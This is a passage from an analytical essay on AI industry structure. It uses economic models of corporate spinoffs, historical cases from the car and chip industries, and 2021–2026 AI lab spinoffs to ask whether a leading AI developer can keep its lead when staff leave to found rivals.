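If the researcher has a weight of 0.1, the company's strategy is 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 3, which is 3.4. The gap between 7 and 3.4 is 3.6, and its square, 12.96, is more than 10, so the researcher leaves. With a weight of 0.3, the company picks 4.2, the squared gap falls to 7.84, and the researcher stays. The leadership keeps somebody it needs by moving 1.2 points from its preferred strategy of 3.

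But suppose the exit cost drops to 7, perhaps because investors have become keener on AI. The squared gap of 7.84 is now too large, and the same researcher with the same influence walks out. To keep everyone, the leadership has to give the researcher more weight, but it can't give too much, because the people who want 3 can also leave. If they face the same exit cost, the range of workable compromises narrows quickly as leaving gets cheaper:

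| Exit cost | Researcher's weight that keeps both sides |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 to 0.79 |
| 7 | 0.34 to 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| 4 or less | none |

The fairest compromise is 5, halfway between the two sides. It is 2 points from each, so the squared gap is 4 for both. A compromise can keep both sides only if the exit cost is above 4, a quarter of the squared distance between them (4² = 16). If the exit cost is below 4, at least one side leaves whatever the company does.

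A low exit cost can therefore make a split unavoidable, even if the leadership listens carefully. According to the argument at the start of this section, the leader is to blame for overruling people. In the example, that criticism is fair when the exit cost is 10 and the researcher's weight is 0.1, because a modest concession would have prevented the split, but it is unfair when the exit cost is 3.

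Accommodating one researcher can also drive out another. Suppose a second researcher, who has no influence on decisions, thinks the company is much too cautious and wants 1. When the company picks 3.4, this researcher's squared gap is 5.76. If the company moves to 4.2 to please the first researcher, the squared gap rises to 10.24, which exceeds an exit cost of 10, so the second researcher leaves. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2020, when accepting the terms that might have kept Amodei could have meant losing Brockman.

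Klepper and Thompson's model simplifies real disputes. It assumes that people state their views honestly, but a researcher who wants 7 and has a weight of 0.3 could claim to want 9 and move the company to 4.8. It also ignores the value of waiting. Someone who resigns gives up the chance that next year's evidence will change the managers' minds, so people probably stay longer than the model implies. Amodei stayed at OpenAI for about three years after he first considered resigning. Part of his complaint was also that he no longer trusted Altman, which a scale of caution doesn't measure.

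### Which companies split

Klepper and Thompson built their model to explain five patterns that studies of cars, tyres, lasers, disk drives, chips and several other industries had found:

- A company's chance of producing a spinoff rises with age at first and then falls. In cars and lasers it peaked at about age 14.
- The chance is higher around the time when another company buys it, particularly one from a different industry, and when a new chief executive arrives, particularly from outside.
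- Better companies produce spinoffs at a higher rate.
- Better companies produce better spinoffs.
- Spinoffs do better than other new companies, and at least as well as established companies that move in from related industries.

Not every industry fits all five; disk-drive makers, for instance, showed no peak in middle age. But the link between a company's quality and its spinoffs is strong, and it bears on the idea of a single leader. According to Klepper, carmakers that were at some point among the industry's leaders produced 9.4 spinoffs per hundred years of operation, against 2.5 for the rest. About 20% of the leaders' spinoffs became leaders themselves, compared with 5% of other carmakers' spinoffs. In chips, top-20 producers had spinoffs at three times the rate of smaller companies.

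Leading companies produce more spinoffs partly because they are bigger. The top-20 chipmakers were on average more than ten times the size of the others, so they produced fewer spinoffs per employee. Spinoffs per employee is a poor measure, though, because most founders were senior managers or top engineers, and a company with ten times the staff doesn't have ten times as many of those. The rate per company also matters more when considering a single leader. The company with the longest lead is the most likely to produce a competitor, and its competitors are likely to be good. In Klepper and Thompson's model, this happens because a talented dissenter makes the parent better before leaving and the spinoff better afterwards.

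When a firm changes hands, the new owners bring in their own people, which reduces the weight given to existing managers' views. A manager who was only just content with the firm's strategy no longer is. Klepper studied carmakers that had at least one spinoff and were taken over by an owner from outside the industry. They produced spinoffs at a rate of 15% a year around the time of the takeover and 7% in other years.

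This is a problem for proposals to create a single leader by merging several developers, such as those Forethought examined. A merger would cut the influence of many senior researchers at once, and their companies already disagree about safety. If AI followed the pattern from cars, the merged project would be most likely to split soon after its creation, unless the government behind it could stop people from leaving or investors from backing them.

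Anthropic fits the pattern for changes of control less well. Altman took charge of OpenAI in early 2018 and Anthropic's founders left almost three years later, whereas Klepper counted only spinoffs up to two years after a takeover. They also left early by the standards of the car and laser industries, when OpenAI was only five years old. If AI companies did follow those industries, OpenAI would now be approaching the age at which its staff are most likely to leave and compete with it.

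### How Fairchild's staff left

Fairchild soon became one of the two most important companies in the new chip industry. It invented the planar process, which turned transistor-making from a handicraft into something like printing. Robert Noyce, one of the eight who had left Shockley, realised the same process could connect many transistors into a circuit on one chip. By 1966 Fairchild had 13% of the American market for chips and transistors, and about 30% of the market for integrated circuits.

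By then Fairchild had already lost people over the integrated circuit, the invention that made it famous. The first integrated circuits performed worse than circuits built from separate parts, and selling them meant competing with Fairchild's own customers. Two groups of employees thought the company was moving too slowly, and in 1961 they left to found Amelco and Signetics. Klepper and Thompson think Gordon Moore, another of the original eight and the head of research at the time, failed to see how much the integrated circuit could do.

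By 1968 Moore was frustrated too, because Fairchild led the industry in research on a new type of chip, MOS, but kept its laboratory separate from its factories and couldn't turn the research into products. He and Noyce left that year and founded Intel. Charles Sporck, the head of production, had already gone to National Semiconductor because Fairchild's owners gave him little recognition and few stock options. Jerry Sanders, the head of marketing, left to found AMD in 1969 after clashing with a new boss from Motorola.

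Klepper counts 24 direct spinoffs from Fairchild. By 1975 Fairchild's market share had fallen to 9%, while National, Intel, Signetics and AMD together held 24%. The Computer History Museum, in its history of the company, concludes that Fairchild never fully recovered from the loss of talent. National bought Fairchild in 1987.

Fairchild's position suffered badly, but it had never been the largest company in the industry. Texas Instruments was the largest, with 17% to 20% of the market in every year from 1957 to 1985 for which Klepper gives figures. Intel did not overtake Texas Instruments until after 1985, at least 17 years after Moore and Noyce resigned. National, the quickest of the spinoffs, passed Fairchild within eight years. These declines were slow, though that might not reassure a developer whose lead over its rivals is a matter of months.

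### How Olds lost its lead

Olds Motor Works is a clearer case of an outright leader that lost its place. It built the first best-selling American car, a small one-cylinder runabout. To pay for the move into cars, Ransom Olds, who ran the company, had given up control to Samuel Smith, a wealthy businessman who knew little about manufacturing. Smith and his son wanted to build larger cars, which Olds opposed, and the two sides also clashed over whether to change the production process to reduce defects. The Smiths forced Olds out in 1904, and he founded a competitor, Reo, with money from some of his previous shareholders.

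Two years later the head of sales, Roy Chapin, and the chief engineer, Howard Coffin, designed a four-cylinder car as a compromise between the runabout and the larger models the Smiths preferred. The Smiths withdrew their support at the last minute, and Chapin and Coffin left to build it elsewhere. In 1909 the pair founded Hudson with two other former Olds managers. In all, seven spinoffs came out of Olds, mostly within a few years.

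Olds had 26% of the American car market in 1905. By 1910 it was no longer among the leading firms, and General Motors owned it. But the people who had left did not take most of its business. Reo, Hudson, and Chapin and Coffin's first company together had only about 11% of the market in 1910. The new leaders were Ford, with 18%, and Buick, with 17%. Former Olds employees founded neither company, although Olds's suppliers helped both get started. Know-how can reach rivals through suppliers as well as former staff, and when a leader loses ground after a split, the rival that benefits may have had no part in the dispute.

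### Whether departures cause the decline

Olds and Fairchild may have been in trouble anyway. Klepper and Thompson acknowledge that both companies were declining when most of their spinoffs left. Their model leaves out competition between a parent and its spinoffs, so it can't show whether the spinoffs contributed to the decline. Economists have long disagreed about whether such founders profit at their former employers' expense or leave because those employers are already failing.

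The order of events gives some indication of whether departures cause decline or result from it. Olds was at its peak when the Smiths forced out its founder, so that departure came before the decline. Fairchild was still growing when its first dissenters left in 1961. Their departure may even have helped it, because its managers put more effort into their own integrated circuits after seeing how well Amelco's and Signetics' were selling.

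In the model, misleading evidence leads the majority in a firm to choose the wrong strategy, and this mistake causes both the poor results before a split and the departures. This seems to fit Olds, which lost its market and its engineers because the Smiths preferred large cars. If so, a leader that ignored good advice would lose ground even if nobody could resign.

Companies that take up new ideas themselves do better than the spinoffs they would otherwise compete with, according to the Strategic Management Society's *SMJ study highlights how new establishments of parent firms outperform spinouts*. This is some evidence that listening to dissenters would have helped the companies they left.

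Cabral and Wang (2010), in *Spin-offs*, used data on 776 American carmakers to try to separate departures that damage a company from departures caused by a company's troubles. Their example of the first is Lozier, a luxury carmaker whose top designer and several executives left together in 1913. It stopped production the next year. Their example of the second is Emerson, where promoters had pocketed investors' money. Two of its founders left in 1917, after court proceedings had begun, and their new company was in receivership within two years.

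Lesser carmakers normally had about a 20% chance of closing in a given year, and a 38% chance in a year when they produced a spinoff. But the increase was clear only when the spinoff itself failed within about a year, which suggests that many of these founders were leaving a company that was already failing. For leading carmakers, Cabral and Wang found no measurable effect, but their estimate is very imprecise. It is compatible with anything from an eighth of the usual odds of closing to seven times the usual odds. It also measures only whether a company stayed in business, which is a much lower bar than whether it stayed ahead.

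Two other studies suggest that a parent company can eventually benefit. *A Good Riddance?* found that disk-drive companies whose spinoffs had advanced technology fell behind technically at first, but later outperformed companies that had no spinoffs. *When Do Spinouts Enhance Parent Firm Performance?*, a study of American carmakers, links departures to better results at the parent when the departures ended a conflict among its leaders. A frontier AI developer might not have time to recover, since a rival could overtake it during the initial setback.

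### The failures and the people who stayed

Intel and Hudson are famous because they succeeded. Of the 24 companies that came directly out of Fairchild, seven reached the top 20, and only 15 of the 142 car spinoffs became leading producers. Most overruled dissenters who start a company will therefore never threaten their old employer. But the risk grows for a leader that keeps losing people. If each spinoff has a one-in-five chance of becoming a serious rival, as those of the leading carmakers did, and the outcomes are independent, there is about an even chance that at least one of three spinoffs will become a serious rival.

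The five patterns are based on failed companies as well as successful ones. For *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters*, Klepper (2009) traced the origins of all 725 companies that entered the American car industry between 1895 and 1966, including the many that soon disappeared. The evidence about founders' motives is weaker because it mainly covers the leading spinoffs, and some of it comes from the founders themselves, who had an incentive to remember their bosses as having rejected a good idea.

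A bigger gap is that a list of spinoffs leaves out companies that overruled their engineers and kept them all. These studies show that many important spinoffs began with a disagreement. But the argument about a single leader depends on how often disagreements lead to spinoffs, and nobody has counted the disagreements after which everyone stayed.

### What it cost to start a rival

Few founders in cars and chips could fund a company themselves. They raised money from customers, suppliers and relatives. Chip founders also raised it from venture capitalists, many of whom had worked in the industry and could judge an idea that the founders' employer had rejected. Klepper doubts that plentiful capital explains the rise of Detroit or Silicon Valley. Neither place started with an unusual amount of it, and he thinks investors came because there were companies worth backing. This supports the claim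 that a leader's success makes its dissenters easier to fund.

The sums were small, however. AMD began with about $100,000, while Anthropic's first funding round was over a hundred times as large, even after inflation. An exit cost on that scale would let a leader go much further against its staff's wishes before any of them founded a competitor. A company's success can also raise the exit cost if the company shares the gains with the people who might leave. Fairchild's owners had not done so, and Sporck gave up very little when he went to National.

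## The case that a leader can outlast departures

A well-known AI researcher who wants to start a company now has little trouble raising money. Jeff Dean, a former chief scientist of Google, founded Discovery Loop with three others in August 2026. Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that the company had raised $1.2 billion by the start of December, about ten times as much as Anthropic's first round. Rojas reports in *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (2026) that Mirendil, whose staff came from several frontier developers, raised $200 million in June and another $1 billion in November.

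Klepper and Thompson's model predicts that companies will split more often when leaving costs less. But the exit cost in their model is only the cost of starting a company, and catching up with the leader costs far more. So a leader could lose people to new companies every month and still stay ahead if few of those companies can afford to compete, many don't try, and larger companies hire back some of the other founders.

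### The cost of catching up

Frontier developers rarely publish what a single training run costs. Their annual spending on computing power is a better guide anyway, because it includes the experiments a team needs before it knows how to do the run. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, or $137 million a day. At that rate, Mirendil's $1 billion would last a week and Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion about nine days. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, has raised about $8 billion, which would last two months.

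New laboratories led by researchers, known in the industry as "neolabs", have together raised a little over $40 billion since 2024, according to Radical Ventures, an investment firm that co-led Discovery Loop's funding round. That is less than OpenAI plans to spend on computing power in one year.

This comparison exaggerates the gap, because OpenAI uses many of its chips to answer customers' requests. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) points out that a young company without customers can use most of its chips for research. But even if OpenAI spent only a fifth of the $50 billion on research, Discovery Loop could match that spending for just six weeks.

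The cost is also rising quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, a spinoff that took two years to assemble a team and train its first model would have to spend sixteen times as much on computing power at the end as at the start to keep up the same fraction of Anthropic's spending.

Data centres are a similarly large obstacle. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2025 that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion. The forecasting company FutureSearch expects Safe Superintelligence to have 0.29 gigawatts by the end of 2028 (*When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*). By Huang's estimate, that much capacity would cost about $15 billion to $17 billion, around twice what Safe Superintelligence has raised.

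Most spinoffs rent computing power, often from companies with AI projects of their own. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google has invested in Mirendil and supplies it with cloud computing, although Mirendil's chief executive, Behnam Neyshabur, used to co-lead a team at Google DeepMind. Google's parent company, Alphabet, invested in Discovery Loop. Google therefore stands to gain if these spinoffs succeed, and it has some influence over how fast Mirendil can grow.

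Most of an AI developer's spending goes to computing power, which departing staff leave behind. Wallstreetcn's *Is the Core of AI Competition Shifting* (2026) cites Epoch AI data showing that computing power accounted for 57% to 70% of costs at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion of its $9.7 billion total on it in 2025. But staff can still matter a great deal despite their small share of the budget, because a researcher who knows which experiments are worth running can save a developer, or a rival, a large part of its computing bill.

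A spinoff with a rich enough backer can get around part of the capital barrier, because it doesn't need to raise the whole cost of a data centre from ordinary investors. Nvidia sells most of its chips to a few very large customers and has an interest in creating more of them. In July 2026 it put $5 billion into Safe Superintelligence and gave the company priority access to its next generation of hardware. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that Safe Superintelligence expects the money to increase its computing power tenfold within a year. Nvidia has also made a one-gigawatt commitment to Thinking Machines Lab, another OpenAI spinoff, which is the main basis for FutureSearch's estimate of that company's future computing power. By Huang's estimate, a gigawatt costs at least 25 times what Thinking Machines raised in its first round.

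There is also evidence that newcomers can come close to the frontier for less money. Kahn and Goldman note that young Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have built models that compete with those of the American leaders. Following is cheaper than leading because the follower already knows that a method works and can often read how to do it. A rival that stays a few months behind never takes first place, but it limits how long the leader could pause without losing the lead.

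### Spinoffs that do other work

Many people who leave frontier developers do not plan to build a better chatbot. Three researchers from Google DeepMind founded Emulate in August 2026 to work on world models, which learn to simulate how the physical world behaves and can help train robots. Dina (2026), in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*, notes that the field is less crowded than that of large language models. Miles Wang left OpenAI the same summer to work on drug discovery, and several other OpenAI researchers planned to join him. Dina (2026), in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*, reported that he was in talks to raise about $200 million, but Wang disputed both the sum and the published description of his company.

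Some neolabs could help the leader. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco lab that raised $1 billion in October 2026, is trying to train AI with less data and computing power. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reported that the lab plans to eventually sell its technology to other companies to make their AI cheaper. OpenAI or Anthropic could buy it, and would gain more from it than a small rival would because they have more chips to use it on.

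The high cost of competing probably explains some of these choices, but others reflect a real belief that the leaders are using the wrong method. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that large language models will not reach human-level intelligence, and he left to found AMI Labs, which works on world models. If he is right, a leader's computing power will protect it less, because the leader will have spent its money on the wrong kind of model.

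It is less clear whether Discovery Loop will compete with OpenAI. Its stated purpose of solving problems in machine learning, science and engineering suggests that it would serve researchers instead, though it lists machine learning first. Dean writes that the company has run more than 5,000 automated "improvement loops", in which AI agents try to improve its own models and infrastructure. If that works, the company could use the same system to build general models.

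### Founders who go back

In 2024, three young AI companies lost their founders to much larger ones. Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, co-founders of Inflection, along with most of the company's staff. Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and much of his team, and Google rehired Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left to found Character.AI. In each case the larger company paid to license the smaller one's technology instead of buying the business. The smaller companies kept operating, but without the people who might have made them serious rivals.

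Thinking Machines has also lost people. Its founder, Mira Murati, left her job as OpenAI's chief technology officer in late 2024 and took 20 colleagues with her, according to The Decoder. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in July 2025. In one week in January 2026, five of its staff left, and four of them went to OpenAI, including cofounders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz. Another cofounder, Andrew Tulloch, had already gone to Meta.

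Kahn and Goldman suggest several reasons why people left Thinking Machines for larger companies. The larger companies could pay more in cash, and their shares were easier to sell or closer to a public listing. They also had more chips for research and existing products, whereas Thinking Machines had said little about what it would make. A former OpenAI researcher who knew people at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that money was the main reason. Thinking Machines was then trying to raise money at a $50 billion valuation, and the same researcher suspected that OpenAI also wanted to disrupt Murati's fundraising, since investors dislike seeing founders leave. That is one person's guess, but hiring founders away would be a cheap way to weaken a possible rival.

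A company can also refuse such offers. Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025, and when Sutskever turned it down, Meta hired his co-founder Daniel Gross. Nvidia still invested $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence a year later.

These moves reduce the number of independent developers, as the argument for a single leader requires, but they don't always help the developer that people originally left. OpenAI recovered some of its staff from Thinking Machines, and Google recovered Character.AI's founders. But many of Inflection's senior people had come from Google DeepMind and ended up at Microsoft, and Meta gained people from two OpenAI spinoffs. When a spinoff collapses, its best people may therefore go to one of the leader's rivals that has plenty of chips.

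Character.AI also shows that the disagreement behind a departure can end. Its founders left Google because the company would not release a chatbot they had built. It took the huge success of a competitor's chatbot, ChatGPT, to change Google's mind, and Google had released its own chatbot by the time the founders returned.

### Fourteen spinoffs since 2021

The table covers fourteen companies whose founders had worked at a leading AI developer or helped found one. It lists Anthropic for comparison. The sums are approximate, and companies do not always disclose whether a figure includes debt or computing credits.

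| Company | Parent | Stated reason for leaving | Money raised | General models aimed at the frontier? | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | Safety, and distrust of its leadership | Over $60 billion | Yes | Frontier developer |
| Character.AI | Google | Google would not release their chatbot | $190 million | Not since 2024 | Founders back at Google |
| Adept | Google, OpenAI | To build AI that operates software | $415 million | No | Chief executive and much of the team went to Amazon |
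| Inflection | Google DeepMind | To build a personal assistant | $1.5 billion | Not since 2024 | Co-founders and most staff went to Microsoft |
| xAI | OpenAI | Musk's objections to OpenAI's direction | $40 billion, partly debt | Yes | Part of SpaceX; frontier developer |
| Mistral | Meta, Google DeepMind | To build open models in Europe | Over $3 billion | Yes | Independent, behind the frontier |
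| Reflection AI | Google DeepMind | To build open models in the US | Over $2 billion | Yes | Not at the frontier |
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI | To build safe AI without commercial pressure | $8 billion | Yes | About 50 staff, nothing released |
| Thinking Machines | OpenAI | To pursue her own research (Murati) | $2 billion | Yes | First model out, well behind the frontier |
| AMI Labs | Meta | Language models are the wrong method | $1 billion | No, world models | Research stage |
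| Ineffable Intelligence | Google DeepMind | To build AI that learns from its own experience | $1.1 billion | By a different method | Research stage |
| Mirendil | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others | To have AI agents do AI research | $1.2 billion | Small models so far | One published training result |
| Emulate | Google DeepMind | To build world models | In talks for up to $700 million | No | Research stage |
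| Discovery Loop | Google | To build AI for science and engineering | $1.2 billion | Not its stated aim | 43 staff, early results |

Five of the fourteen began with a known disagreement: Anthropic, Character.AI, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and AMI Labs. Only Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence were clearly founded by people who left because they wanted more caution. Elon Musk has also given safety as a reason for founding xAI, along with objections to OpenAI's commercial turn and to the political slant he saw in its models. Character.AI's founders wanted less caution than Google did, so a leader that accommodated every dissenter would not necessarily become safer.

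Two of the fourteen, Anthropic and xAI, became frontier developers. xAI's Grok 4 topped some independent rankings in July 2025, a little over two years after the company began. The company, now called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 in July 2026. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covered it alongside new models from OpenAI and Meta. Epoch AI places SpaceXAI among the five laboratories with the most computing power at the end of 2025, probably in fifth place.

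Thinking Machines shows how far behind even a rich spinoff can be. Ghaffary (2026), in *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*, reported that the company released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026 and admitted that it was not the strongest available. FutureSearch describes the company as far from the frontier, with its two best models scoring 25 and 26 on an index of general ability in October.

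Only two of the fourteen companies have reached the frontier, which gives some support to the view that a leader can outlast departures. But both are among the five that began with a disagreement. Founders who are angry with their old employer may be more determined to compete with it directly than founders who left to pursue a new idea, which they can do anywhere.

There are far too few cases to prove this, and both successes had unusual advantages. Anthropic's founders had led the work on GPT-3 and started when catching up was much cheaper. Musk, who founded xAI, was one of the richest people in the world. He had also left OpenAI in 2018, five years before he founded xAI, so xAI is a doubtful example of what happens when staff leave, and excluding it leaves Anthropic as the only success.

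Safe Superintelligence is also hard to classify. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* attributes Sutskever's break with Altman to a dispute over safety and profit. Hetzner (2024) recounts that Sutskever helped lead a November 2023 attempt to remove Altman that failed within days. But when Sutskever resigned, he said publicly that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, though he may have said so only to leave on good terms.

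Other founders have similar reasons to keep quiet. They and their old employer may have agreed not to criticise each other, as Anthropic's founders and OpenAI did, and they may hope that employer will invest in them, as Alphabet did in Discovery Loop. Five is therefore the minimum number of companies that began with a disagreement.

The table is also biased towards companies that raised a lot of money. It leaves out spinoffs that failed quietly and people who strengthened an existing rival by joining it. It measures only how the spinoffs did, but a parent can also lose months of work when a team leaves, even if the new company fails. And six of the fourteen companies are less than two years old.

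FutureSearch has tried to forecast when six of these companies will first have a frontier model. By its definition, a released model counts if it ranks in the top five on a recognised index, and an unreleased one counts if reporting and expert assessment put it at that level. The median dates are:

- Safe Superintelligence: April 2031
- Reflection AI: October 2031
- Thinking Machines: January 2032
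- Ineffable Intelligence: October 2036
- Discovery Loop: January 2038
- AMI Labs: June 2039

FutureSearch admits these dates are hard to estimate, and its range for AMI Labs runs from 2030 to never. xAI needed little more than two years, which makes the dates look late, but it had tens of billions of dollars. Only Safe Superintelligence among these six has raised even a fifth as much.

### What happens to the parent afterwards

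A parent company could be worse off for losing people even if their spinoff never catches up. David McKendrick, James Wade and Jonathan Jaffee tested this on hard disk drive makers in *A Good Riddance?*. They compared the technological performance of companies that had produced spinoffs with those that had not, accounting for how advanced the spinoff's technology was and the time since the spinoff began.

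On average, having a spinoff was associated with better technological performance at the parent company. When the spinoff was technically advanced, the parent suffered an early setback and later recovered. Both the setback and the recovery were larger when the spinoff was more successful.

McKendrick and his colleagues offer two explanations. Established companies tend to keep doing the same things as their market changes, and a departure can force them to adjust. A successful spinoff also makes the parent look like a good place for ambitious people to work. In AI, a young researcher might join Google DeepMind partly because people who leave it can raise a billion dollars.

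But the later gains could simply reflect how good the companies already were. Better companies tend to produce better spinoffs, as Klepper found in cars and chips, and a company good enough to train such founders might have outperformed its competitors even if they had stayed. The study also measures technological performance, not whether a company stayed ahead.

*Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues, 2004), an earlier study of the same industry, used data from 1977 to 1997 and found that companies strong in both technology and opening up new markets produced fewer spinoffs than companies strong in only one. A likely explanation is that employees leave to build on know-how their company isn't using. Google fits this explanation in the years before ChatGPT, when it led in language model research but was slow to release models. Character.AI's founders and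 some of Adept's left Google in that period.

This finding partly supports the case that a leader can outlast departures, since a developer that both invents and sells the best models should lose fewer staff who go on to found rivals. But the argument for a single leader is that it could use its lead to hold models back until they are safe. A developer that did so would have strong technology but a weak market position, and by the same logic its more impatient staff would have a reason to leave and sell the kind of models it was holding back.

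### When AI does much of the research

All this evidence comes from a time when people did most of the research. If AI takes over much of that work, losing a researcher might matter less, but a small group of departing researchers might also be able to do what once took hundreds of people.

The two best public accounts of how much AI is speeding up AI research disagree. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building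 Itself Yet* (2026), its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt also reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute.

Both could be right, since they describe different companies and use different measures, and Anthropic may have gone further in handing research to AI. METR's estimate is harder for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

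Google DeepMind's position also shifted within weeks. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that AI's help in building successor models was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This may still fit the October report. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could be doing a growing share of the work while progress stays at the same rate. But in October the company had credited one model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment, so Kavukcuoglu's remark was at least a change of emphasis.

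An invented formula shows why automation could favour the developer with the most chips. Suppose that research output is

√(C × L)

where C is computing power and L is the number of researchers. A leader and a breakaway developer each have 100 researchers, but the leader has 25 times the computing power, so its output is five times as large. If ten of the leader's researchers leave, its output falls by about 5%. Now suppose AI agents do all the research, and each company can run agents in proportion to its computing power. L then rises in step with C, so output is proportional to C. The leader's advantage grows from five times to 25 times, and losing ten people costs it nothing.

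Nobody is at that point yet. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit that Daniel Kokotajlo runs, calls something close to it the "automated coder" milestone. A company reaches this milestone when it leads in AI and would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. In 2026, the project reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. People would still matter then if they chose which questions the agents worked on. Each of them would direct far more work than a researcher does now, so losing one could do more harm than it does today.

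Faster progress also makes a departing researcher's knowledge go out of date sooner. If a developer improves twice as fast as before, a group that spends a year raising money and building its systems will miss progress that used to take two years.

Mirendil offers some evidence for the opposite view, that automation helps small groups. It announced in October 2026 that one researcher working with AI agents had trained a model from scratch in three and a half months, using less than $10 million of computing power. That sum included the experiments, the final training run and the agents, which wrote more than 99% of the code.

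Dean claims more broadly that Discovery Loop's staff are at least ten times as productive per person as those he has seen elsewhere. If so, its 43 people could do the work of about 430. But he doesn't explain how he measured this, and he made the claim while announcing a funding round and recruiting. It is also unclear how Mirendil's model compares with the best ones, and a project costing $10 million is tiny compared with what frontier developers spend. Neither company has shown that better organisation can make up for its lack of chips.

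Small companies also depend on the leading developers for agents. Mirendil's research platform runs models from Anthropic and OpenAI alongside open-source models and its own. The leaders could raise their prices, refuse to serve a rival, or keep their strongest models for their own research. A breakaway developer that rents its agents would then have fewer and weaker ones. Open-source models limit this leverage because anyone can download them.

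Automation therefore probably makes it easier to leave and start a company, but harder to catch up with a leader that has more chips and better private models. Timing may also help the leader, because FutureSearch's median dates for these spinoffs to reach the frontier begin in 2031, almost three years after Kokotajlo's date for automated coding. If both forecasts are roughly right, companies founded now will reach the frontier after the leaders have automated much of their research. The leavers most likely to threaten that lead are those who know a method for getting much more out of the same computing power, because a rival's agents could use the method within weeks.

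## Whether a rival founded by dissenters makes AI safer or speeds up the race

Anthropic is the only company whose founders clearly left a frontier developer because they wanted more caution and then reached the frontier. The dispute over whether such rivals make AI safer is therefore mostly about Anthropic. Its leaders believe it has made the industry more careful, while critics, including some former employees, believe it has sped the industry up. Both could be right, because a competitor can give other developers better safeguards while leaving them less time to apply them.

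### Anthropic's reasons for competing

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the fullest early statement of the case. It argues that safety researchers need to work on frontier models because the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of written principles. Researchers also need to know whether today's methods will still work on bigger models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only experiments on large models can prove it.

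This is a good argument for giving safety researchers access to frontier models, but a weaker one for founding another company to build them, since researchers could in principle study another developer's. People who did not trust OpenAI had few ways to do that in 2021, but they have more now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. If every developer did the same, outsiders could do some of this research without adding a competitor. They would still depend on the developers for the most expensive experiments, which involve training large models in different ways and comparing the results.

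Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that its safety research on frontier models might speed up the arrival of dangerous ones. It also said that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying obsolete systems. The company called this a balancing act and gave no rule for deciding when it had gone too far in either direction.

The other main argument is that a careful company makes its competitors more careful too, which Amodei (2026) calls a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Other companies can copy the safety methods it publishes, and its risk analyses help the public and governments oversee the industry. It also attracts good researchers, which puts pressure on the companies they turn down. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the other companies why. He says those companies almost always become much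 more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this.

This is Amodei's own account of his company's influence, and he doesn't name the practices. But it's plausible, because researchers are scarce and employers have to compete for them. It also explains why he thinks a safety-minded company needs to be near the frontier, since one with weak models would attract fewer researchers and customers.

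A careful competitor also gives worried researchers somewhere to go. Jan Leike, for example, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024. By Hirschman's reasoning, the option of leaving gives such researchers more influence while they stay, but their employer loses a critic when they go. If most of the industry's cautious researchers end up at one company, the others may become less careful even as that company improves.

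### What other companies copied

Anthropic's best evidence for a race to the top is its responsible scaling policy, a promise to tie the development of stronger models to stronger safeguards. The first version, published in September 2023, was meant to prevent catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Anthropic, 2023).

The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Models at ASL-2, which included Anthropic's own at the time, showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be much help to an attacker. Models at ASL-3 would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some ability to act on their own. Anthropic promised that before training an ASL-3 model, it would have security that could probably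 stop criminals from stealing it. It also promised not to release the model if expert testers found a catastrophic risk, and to pause if its ability to build stronger models got ahead of its safety measures.

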